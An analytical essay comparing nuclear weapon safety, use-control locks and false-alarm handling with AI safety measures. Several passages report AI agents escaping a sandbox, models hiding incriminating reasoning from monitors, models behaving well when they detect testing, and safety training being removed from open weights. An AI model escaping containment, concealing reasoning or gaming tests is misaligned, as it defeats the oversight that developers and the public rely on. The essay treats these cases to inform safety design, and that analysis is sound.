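Strong and weak links do little to prevent an impact or a fire from setting off the conventional explosive directly. One-point safety is supposed to keep such a blast from becoming nuclear, but the blast can still scatter plutonium, as it did at Palomares.

Insensitive high explosive takes a much stronger shock to detonate than conventional explosive, so it is far more likely to survive a crash or burn in a fire without exploding. It also holds less energy for its volume, which is a problem in missile warheads, where space is tight. Fire can also spread plutonium more slowly, without an explosion, because the metal melts at about 640°C, well below the temperature of a fuel fire. A fire-resistant pit therefore encloses the plutonium in a shell with a much higher melting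 point, though the shell may fail in burning rocket propellant, which is hotter than a fuel fire. In 2014 Weaver listed insensitive high explosive and fire-resistant pits among the features that future weapons might include. Both make contamination less likely, but they don't replace strong links, because the weapon's own detonators must be able to set off even an insensitive explosive.

### Multiplying small numbers

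It is almost impossible to build a single switch and show that it fails only once in a million accidents. The fourth principle, independence, avoids the need to do so. Designers nest several safety subsystems inside one another and require each to fail no more than once in a thousand times. A weapon normally has three. If they fail independently, the chance of all three failing is at most one in a billion, Walske's limit for normal environments. Designers expect to lose one of the three in an accident, and the chance of the other two both failing is at most one in a million, his limit for accidents.

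The multiplication is valid only if one event cannot take out both subsystems. Brewer (2009), in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety*, quotes a rule from a colleague that each subsystem must do its job "even if the other subsystems are defeated, damaged, or fail". It is easy to work out what happens when they fall short of this. Let p be the chance that a subsystem fails in an accident, and c the share of those failures due to a cause that defeats both. The chance of losing both is then

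P = cp + (1 − c)²p²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures in the same accident. If p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 per cent, the first term is 1 in 100,000 and the second is about 1 in 1,000,000. Their sum is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the limit. The table repeats the calculation for other values of c, and for a design with a third subsystem that the same causes would also defeat.

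| Share of failures with a common cause | Two subsystems, failures per million accidents | Three subsystems, failures per million accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

Adding a third subsystem makes the weapon a thousand times safer if the subsystems fail independently, but reduces the risk by only about a tenth if 1 per cent of failures have a common cause. Engineers should therefore look for common causes before adding another subsystem.

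A shared cause can be hard to recognise because the failures it produces may look nothing alike. In one of Brewer's examples, a single lightning strike shorts one part, burns another, melts a third and moves a fourth to an unsafe position. The usual defence is to make the subsystems as different as possible. Separate teams can design them to use different materials and run on different kinds of energy. The subsystems can also differ in timing. Brewer describes one interlock that takes ten seconds to move, so a short jolt will not open it, and another that resists a slow, steady push because it springs back unless it operates within three-tenths of a second.

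People can share causes of failure too. Brewer warns that someone who checks a colleague's work usually expects few errors and so misses more of them, and that factories that add inspectors may then speed up the line. In both cases, people's behavior makes the extra check less independent than it appears.

### Physics in place of tests

Brewer calculates that engineers would need about 700 tests without a failure to have just 50 per cent confidence that one subsystem fails less than once in a thousand times, and about 3,000 to have 95 per cent confidence. Each result would hold for only one set of conditions. The tests often destroy the hardware, so running this many is out of the question for most parts. Even if a laboratory could afford to test each subsystem separately, it would learn nothing about causes that make several fail together. To rule those out, it would need the millions of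 realistic crash tests that testing subsystems separately was meant to avoid.

Brewer acknowledges in slides from Sandia that testing cannot prove that a design meets the numerical requirements. The laboratory instead asserts that it does, based on first-principles engineering, limited tests, quality control and expert judgement. Designers rely on physical properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength, according to Donnell. If two materials sit side by side and one has a melting point hundreds of degrees lower, that one will melt first almost regardless of how the fire began.

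For the same reason, designers prefer passive safeguards. An airbag is an active safeguard because it protects the driver only if a sensor detects the crash and triggers it, while a wall is passive because it only has to stay in place. The weak link is a less clear example of a passive safeguard, since it has to change in order to work, but it needs no sensor or command because the same heat that threatens the strong links melts it. Designers also try to keep the number of safety-critical parts small so that they can understand each one thoroughly.

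Nobody has measured the "one in a million" figure, and it is partly expert opinion. It is best read as a design rule that requires two separate barriers in any accident, each with plenty of margin, and not as an observed rate. The claims it rests on are much firmer, because a laboratory can put a capacitor and a switch in the same furnace and see which fails first.

The designers' claim that a weapon is safe is an assertion, so other people must be able to challenge it. For each weapon, the designers write a Nuclear Safety Specification, which explains how its features meet the requirements. A separate assessment department, with its own managers and funding, then tries to find fault with it. According to Donnell, the designers bear the entire burden of proving the design safe, and every design falls short of the ideal in some respects.

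### Safety cases for AI

Many other industries would call this kind of document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use such arguments to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

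On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when a grader judges that it has succeeded. The guidelines cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as treating safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

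By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes it has already introduced, and describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before release. Seven weeks is little time to turn an aspiration into a working method, so the safety cases are probably early versions. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Sandia's assessors are also insiders, but their separate funding makes it easier for them to take unpopular positions.

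OpenAI's safeguards follow much the same logic as ENDS. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access, in sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. It surrounds the sandboxes with virtual machines and a network perimeter. These layers isolate the model, and the company expects that if one fails, another will prevent or limit the harm.

Monitoring is harder to fit into the scheme. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It aims to raise an alert within half an hour. If staff cannot establish within another half hour that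 a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. Stopping in case of doubt is a fail-safe rule, but the system as a whole protects people only if the classifiers detect the problem. Even then, software can do a lot in the hour this process may take.

A closer counterpart of the weak link would be a training run that needs a constant signal from its monitor and stops as soon as the signal is lost. Even that would be a less reliable safeguard than the weak link, because a melted capacitor cannot work again, whereas stopping a program does not disable a copy of the model running elsewhere.

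### Do the layers fail separately?

An AI model that monitors another may be much like it. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If one model monitors a copy of itself, or a model trained on the same data, both may misjudge the same harmful action as reasonable. Even different models can share a weakness if one developer trained both to recognise the same list of bad behaviours, because a new kind of misbehaviour would not be on the list. Nobody knows what share of failures two such models have in common. If it were 10 per cent, two safeguards that each failed once in a thousand times would fail together about once in ten thousand, a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent.

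One layer can also damage another. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before acting. If the grader that assigns rewards in training can also read this reasoning, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of it, which gives the monitor less to find. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders. Nuclear engineers have a similar concern about chains of events that link one subsystem to another.

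The most difficult form of dependence comes from the model's own capability. Brewer defines two safeguards as independent if the state of one gives no information about the state of the other. If a model finds a way out of its sandbox, that is strong evidence that it is capable and persistent, which makes it more likely to have got past the monitor too. So a developer needs to know how often the monitor fails when the sandbox has already failed. That rate will be higher than the monitor's average failure rate on ordinary traffic.

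Some of the nuclear remedies apply directly to AI. A developer can use a monitor from another company, train it on different data, and have a separate team look for dependencies. It can also build some layers without a model, such as a computer with no network connection, which has nothing in common with a classifier. Brewer's question about the unique signal also applies: if someone changed the password that protects a system, which files would need editing? Any of those files that an AI agent can read is a weakness.

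### A hazard that looks for gaps

ENDS guards against hazards such as fire and stray current, which can get past a barrier only by chance. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, may treat a barrier as one more obstacle and keep trying until something works. OpenAI agents did break out of a test environment in July 2026, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

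Persistence makes an agent more likely to get past a barrier. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. An accident amounts to perhaps one attempt. An agent that makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one that learns from its failures will do better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the similar point that persistence gives models trained for long tasks more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Allowing only one try, as the strong link does, would help, but most computer systems have to tolerate a few mistakes from legitimate users.

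Incompatibility is the hardest of these principles to apply to AI. A unique signal protects a warhead in a fire because a fire does not produce 24-step patterns. A language model can produce any pattern of characters, so an unusual command offers protection only if it is also secret, and only for as long as people keep it secret. This is a problem for security engineers, who have always had to deal with intelligent opponents, and it has no solution as simple as a part that reliably melts at a known temperature.

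Tests also reveal less about AI models than about weapon components. A switch burns in a test furnace much as it would in a crash at the same temperature, but a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. For this reason, OpenAI's September guidelines call for developers to track whether models do this and to set thresholds beyond which work must stop. AI developers have a large advantage in that software tests destroy nothing and a company can run thousands of them overnight, but the tests are useful only to the extent that they resemble real use. During limited internal use of a model for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its evaluations before deployment had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The weapons laboratories learned in the same way in the early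 1960s, one accident at a time, before they had a theory of how burning components behave.

Developers can also try to change the hazard itself, which weapon designers could not do with fire. If alignment training worked reliably, an agent would not look for gaps in its containment. OpenAI does not yet count on this, and during training it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or cross other boundaries, so that engineers can close the gaps the models find. This is probably the best test available, because the models actively search for weaknesses, as fire does not. But it can only show that the containment holds against those models and the strategies they tried. Developers therefore have to repeat the test for every more capable model, whereas the results of the 1970s furnace tests still apply to the same materials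 today.

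## Preventing unauthorised use

A strong link in a warhead blocks fire and stray current, but it opens for the correct signal no matter who sends it, so stopping a thief or a rogue officer takes other measures. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats safety, security and use control as three separate disciplines. Roughly, security keeps unauthorised people away from the weapon, and use control keeps it from working for anyone who reaches it anyway.

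### Custody, pairs and screening

In the first years after the Second World War, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the American nuclear bombs. When military leaders asked President Truman for them in 1948, he refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Civilian custody was practical while the nuclear capsule was a separate part, since the Air Force could store the bomb casings and the commission could keep the capsules. Custody could not be split this way with sealed-pit weapons, because their nuclear material is built in.

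The armed services therefore needed controls on their own people. Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon or able to complete a critical step alone. Both people must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who cannot tell a test cable from an arming cable does not count as the second person. To launch a Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile, two officers in an underground launch centre must turn keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in a second launch centre normally has to do the same.

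The two-person rule is much weaker if one person can influence the other. To use invented figures, suppose that one officer in 10,000 would attempt an unauthorised launch. Two officers chosen at random would both be willing in about one pairing in 100 million. But if one would-be launcher in a hundred could trick or threaten a partner into helping, about one pairing in 500,000 could attempt a launch, which is 200 times as many.

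Screening is meant to keep people who might launch a weapon without authorisation out of nuclear duties. Since the early 1960s, the US armed forces have run what they now call the Personnel Reliability Program, which excludes people from these duties for drug use, heavy drinking, serious psychological problems or repeated misconduct. Supervisors and doctors have to report changes, so the screening continues for as long as someone holds the job. In the mid-1970s, the programme covered roughly 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year. Those removals may show that the programme worked, but most of the people removed had passed the first check and worked with nuclear weapons.

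### A lock inside the weapon

American custody of nuclear weapons was weakest in Europe. By 1960, allied fighter-bombers with American nuclear bombs attached were ready to take off within minutes. American law required the United States to keep control of these bombs. In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew later recalled that at one base the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle beside a row of armed allied aircraft. The visitors also had reason to worry about coups, since the Turkish army had overthrown its country's government that May.

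Agnew took the problem to engineers at Sandia, who worked out an electrical lock for the bomb. The committee pressed the idea on the new president, and on 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered such locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American troops. The device, which Stevens's history calls by an early name, the "Prescribed Action Link", soon became known as the permissive action link, or PAL.

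A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch in the circuits that arm the weapon. Troops can store, guard and load the weapon without the code, but they cannot arm it. Higher authority sends the code with the order to release the weapon. The crew enters the code through a control box, and the switch then lets the arming signals through.

The first PALs had four-digit codes. Someone who could try a code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, which gave an American force time to respond but wouldn't stop a thief who could hide the weapon for that long. Later models used six digits and then twelve, and locked themselves after too many wrong entries. If a lock allows ten tries, a guesser has a 1 in 1,000 chance against four digits, 1 in 100,000 against six and 1 in 100 billion against twelve. Designers also buried the switch deep inside the weapon, so that bypassing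 it would mean taking apart and rebuilding much of the warhead. Some weapons have a separate command that troops can use to ruin vital components if they are about to lose the weapon. A thief with enough time and skill could still remove the plutonium for another bomb.

### Why the military objected

The armed services already disliked any extra switch that might stop a weapon from detonating. Permissive action links (PALs) added a second worry, because even if the lock worked perfectly, the crew still had to receive the code, perhaps after an attack had destroyed headquarters and the radio links. Commanders could reasonably fear being unable to use intact weapons in a war.

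The Navy relied on this argument most, because submarines are hard to reach and nobody is likely to steal a missile from one at sea. American submarine crews needed no external code to launch their missiles until 1997, when the Navy began locking a key needed for launch in a safe on board. The crew receives the combination with the launch order.

Some officers also found the locks insulting. Britain's Royal Navy objected in the 1960s that it would be "invidious" to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. The BBC reported in 2007 that, until the Royal Air Force retired its nuclear bombs in 1998, it armed them with a key much like one for a bicycle lock. The Navy's objection overlooks the purpose of the locks, which is to guard against the rare untrustworthy officer whom nobody has identified.

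### Were the codes all zeros?

The best-known story about these locks comes from Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. He wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had installed coded locks on the missiles on Robert McNamara's orders, but that Strategic Air Command had quietly set the codes to zeros, which made the locks useless. According to Blair, crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that the dials on the locking panel showed only zeros. He said that this went on until 1977, and that McNamara was outraged when he eventually learned of it.

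In a statement to Congress, which *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The denial is narrow. Blair described a panel that crews kept at zero so that the lock would never get in their way, and if the lock was not in use, the Air Force could truthfully say that crews had no enabling code of zeros. Blair saw the checklist first-hand, but he could only infer why the command had set the dials that way. His account is more likely right than wrong, though it rests on one man's memory and the official statement is against it.

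If Blair is right, a single officer still could not have launched a missile, because the keys and the second launch centre remained. But the only barrier that required something the crews did not already have would have been missing, so a group of officers willing to conspire could have launched one without anything from Washington.

### The president

All these measures make sure that an order comes from the right person, but they don't guard against a bad order from that person. In the United States, the president alone can decide to use nuclear weapons, and the secretary of defense does not have to agree. An aide carries the "football", a case with the war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries the "biscuit", a card of codes that proves his identity. The two-person rule applies to the officers who handle the weapons but not to the decision to use them. A doctor can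 remove a launch officer from nuclear duties but cannot remove a president from them.

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training for Minuteman duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. His question is still hard to answer. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, lists the remaining checks on a president: impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment, and officers who refuse an order that violates the laws of war. The first two take far longer than a launch, and the third depends on officers who are trained to carry out authenticated orders.

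Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The case for the American arrangement is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack, and a second approver might be dead or out of reach. This always/never argument is reasonable for retaliation but has little force for first use, where the president usually has an hour to get a colleague's agreement.

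The president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons has also had exceptions lower in the chain of command. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Advance permission protects against an enemy who kills the president first, but it gives more people the power to decide and, eventually, the codes.

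### Helping rivals lock their weapons

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have good locks on its nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the new American locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Soviet officials would adopt the idea.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why the United States has shared nuclear safety and security technology with some rivals and not with others. The usual explanations are the political damage from sharing and the fear of giving away secrets. Ding adds the nature of the technology. His cases include the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s and Russia after the Cold War.

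Early PALs were simple enough that Soviet engineers who heard that the Americans had put a coded switch in the arming circuit could design their own without help. Later safety and control systems are much more complex, and much of the knowledge of how to build them is tacit, meaning that engineers have it from experience and could not fully write it down. To pass it on, they have to work with the other side's engineers without revealing how their own warheads work. According to Ding, that takes trust, which scientists develop through long and close technical contact.

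American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in the early 1990s, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange information on warhead safety and security. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and was eager to learn. Chinese experts asked about permissive action links (PALs) in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused to share information for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Contact between American and Chinese laboratories ended around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

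Ding's explanation fits these cases, but so does a simpler one based on politics. In the 1990s, Russia was weak, friendly and short of money, while many in Washington already suspected China of espionage. A handful of cases cannot show how much of the difference came from technical contact and how much from politics, especially since good relations make technical contact easier. The distinction between simple and complex technologies is more convincing, because it explains how a speech could be useful at the height of the Cold War, when Americans and Russians hardly trusted each other.

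Pakistan raised the same problem after the attacks of September 2001. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its weapons with equipment such as fences and detectors, but had decided against sharing PALs. American officials feared giving away secrets and breaking the law, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden off switch.

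In September 1991, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union discuss the physical security of their warheads and ways to improve their command systems against unauthorised or accidental use. In a 1996 article, the political scientists Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou examined whether the United States should condemn a new nuclear state, attack its arsenal or help to make it safe. Helping may lead other countries to expect the same assistance once they have built a bomb, and a state with reliable locks on its weapons may feel able to keep more of them ready to fire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, so lawyers have to decide when a safety device counts as part of the weapon.

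Little of this cooperation survives between the United States and China. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford researchers worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on problems such as terrorists obtaining radioactive material. In July 2026, American and Chinese experts held unofficial talks at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to organise the talks, says that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" on the subject (NTI, 2026). That November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*APEC Summit*, 2026), the leaders of the United States, Russia and China promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but gave no specifics about locks or warheads.

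### Guarding model weights

The closest thing in AI to a warhead is the file containing a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model without paying to train it. Unlike stealing a warhead, copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

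In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND list 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. They define five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. They thought AI companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

Some of the measures have close nuclear counterparts. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to approve access to model weights. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft because the weights are large files. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte per second, and somebody might notice the transfer in that time.

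Two-person approval is harder to apply to a model than to a bomb, because a bomb is nearly always in storage, while a company's staff and customers use its models all day. The company can require two approvals for copying the weights to another system, but not for every use. Approvers who get dozens of these requests a week may stop reading them. If AI agents do the engineering, both approvers may be models with the same blind spots. A company would also struggle to copy the military's screening, because few researchers would accept a supervisor who reports on their drinking and mental health.

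Gibbons also compares the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons with the power of an AI company's head to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model would come later and through other people's misuse. Unlike a president, AI executives are not elected, and they answer to investors. She notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in June for the government to have the power to block the deployment of risky models.

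A PAL enforces a chain of command that everyone in the military accepts, but nobody has settled who the legitimate authority over AI use is. When Anthropic refused to drop its objections to certain uses of its models in surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, it lost its contract with the Department of Defense, which then labelled it a "supply chain risk". Courts found the label unlawful. Anthropic saw itself as preventing misuse, while the department thought a supplier had no right to restrict the armed forces. A technical lock would not have resolved the dispute, because they disagreed about who should control it.

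### Selling access and giving away the weights

Gibbons's main argument is that nuclear-style custody conflicts with the AI business. Nuclear states keep their weapons under military guard and never release them, while AI companies earn money by getting their models to as many people as possible, as quickly as possible. If the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, she argues, they need as much protection as nuclear weapons, and it is doubtful whether they can have it once they have spread.

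The conflict is less severe for companies that keep their weights. A customer who uses a model over the internet sends a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the customer's account. Selling access therefore weakens the company's control over how the model is used, but not its custody of the weights. Nuclear weapons have no parallel to this, since nobody sells the use of a warhead.

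Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a computer that never connects to the developer, and deleting the original has no effect on the copies. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, the weights were on a public file-sharing network, and they still circulate. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem, because users can undo that by training the model further. Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). If a developer later discovers that a published model has a dangerous ability, it can't fix the copies people already have.

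There are also good arguments for open release. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, hospitals and companies can run it without sending private data to a supplier, and open release gives a few executives less control over an important technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people could do with an open model compared with closed models or an internet search. They found that most existing studies had not measured this.

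Marginal risk is the right basis for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but it varies between models. In 2024, an open model often added little to what a determined person could already do. A model that finds new software flaws on its own adds much more, and its developer cannot wait for proof of harm before deciding, because publication cannot be undone. The sensible policy is probably to publish the weights of models whose abilities people understand well, and to hold back the newest ones until testers have had time to find out what they can do.

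Staged access is one way to gain that time. Gibbons describes how Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group, so that trusted organisations could repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had the same tool, and how OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. She calls these steps modest. They work best against cyberattacks, because a repaired flaw is no longer useful to an attacker who gets the model a few months later. A few months' delay achieves less if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in that time. In either case, the delay lasts only until another developer releases something similar.

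### What a lock on a model could do

A permissive action link (PAL) sits inside the weapon, so it stays in place after a theft, and someone far away holds the code that unlocks it. An AI developer would like to copy both properties. "PALs for AI" could mean several things, depending on where the lock goes.

The most literal AI equivalent of a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, would be a password lock trained into the model itself. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. It then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough. The paper studied how to uncover abilities that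 a model conceals, but its result also counts against this kind of lock. A thief who has the model's weights can change any of them, including those that make up the lock. Retraining a model takes some data and a few hours on rented chips, which are easier to obtain than the workshop and rare skills needed to bypass a PAL.

The company could also encrypt the weights, so that only processors that had proved they were running approved software could decrypt them. The key could be divided so that no one person holds it. For example, a computer picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the key, and gives each of five people one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and so reveal the key, but two points are compatible with every possible key. This is a mathematical form of the two-person rule that no one can waive. However, the processor has to decrypt the weights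 to use them, so an attacker who gets inside the processor gets the decrypted weights.

A lock could also be built into the chips that run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, discusses chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Such chips might deny a thief the computing power to run a stolen model. But the lock would not affect chips already sold, and every buyer abroad would share Pakistan's worry about a hidden off switch.

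The encrypted file is the most promising of the three, because it protects a model while the company still has custody. None of the three works once a developer has published the weights, and all are designed to stop people rather than the model itself. That is enough for a PAL, because a nuclear weapon cannot try to unlock itself. But an AI agent with legitimate access to its company's systems may be able to ask for the key or find a copy. Gibbons concludes from the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 that nuclear weapons are much easier to protect than AI models.

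### The US–China AI dialogue

The PAL case has also become an argument for talking to China about AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from it that the United States may again find it in its own interest to make a competitor safer, and that experts who start meeting now may make cooperation possible later. But help with AI safety could also improve China's AI, since a method that makes a model more reliable usually makes it more useful. RAND therefore considers it safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting.

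The agreement that followed was close to this advice. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which differ slightly. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text refers to AI, and it schedules the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify what information each side would share.

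Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel between the two countries to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Many break-ins do no lasting damage, so a channel that covered them all might be used every month. If it were limited to serious harm, it might go unused for years and then fail when needed.

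On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to a "major military operation", which is a much narrower promise.

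VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The two governments documented their position better in November 2024, when the White House published a statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

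By late November 2026, two months after the announcement, the visible result was an oral understanding that one side had described. Neither government had publicly reported a formal session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Meanwhile, competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

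If Ding is right, the agenda should start with an incident channel. This is the simple kind of technology, like the idea of a coded switch in 1962, and it can work between governments that distrust each other. Comparing methods for testing models is harder, because a detailed test for dangerous abilities can reveal what a country's best models can do. Engineers would have to know each other well to judge what they can safely say, and American and Chinese AI laboratories have nothing like the years of contact that American and Russian weapons laboratories built up in the 1990s.

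## Handling false alarms of attack

Locks and codes cannot stop a launch that a president orders because of a false warning, so officers have to catch the error earlier, in the few minutes when they work out whether a reported attack is real.

### From a sensor to a decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites gave the first sign of an attack by detecting the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars then looked for the missile itself. They were expected to detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes and an intercontinental missile several minutes later. The two kinds of sensor relied on different physics, so something that fooled a heat detector would seldom also look like a moving object on radar. Warhead designers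 likewise wanted switches that were independent of one another.

The data went to NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado that assessed the warnings, and to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon and a backup site. If anything looked odd, the duty officers held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews began preparing bombers and flying command posts to escape. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president.

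Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,850 missile display conferences, of which 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Four alarms reached the second stage, and none reached the stage involving the president. The officers mostly dismissed harmless detections, because satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also pick up other sources of heat.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine can take much less. Detection and assessment take up part of that time. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote in a memoir that this left the president three to seven minutes (quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

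### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the data somehow crossed into the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

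A built-in check ended the alarm. Officers contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting any attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Satellite data did not confirm the missiles either. The organization says the episode lasted six minutes. The check worked because the false data had entered at NORAD's computers and the sensors were still reporting correctly.

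At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said by telephone that it had no sign of any. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen also showed submarine-launched missiles.

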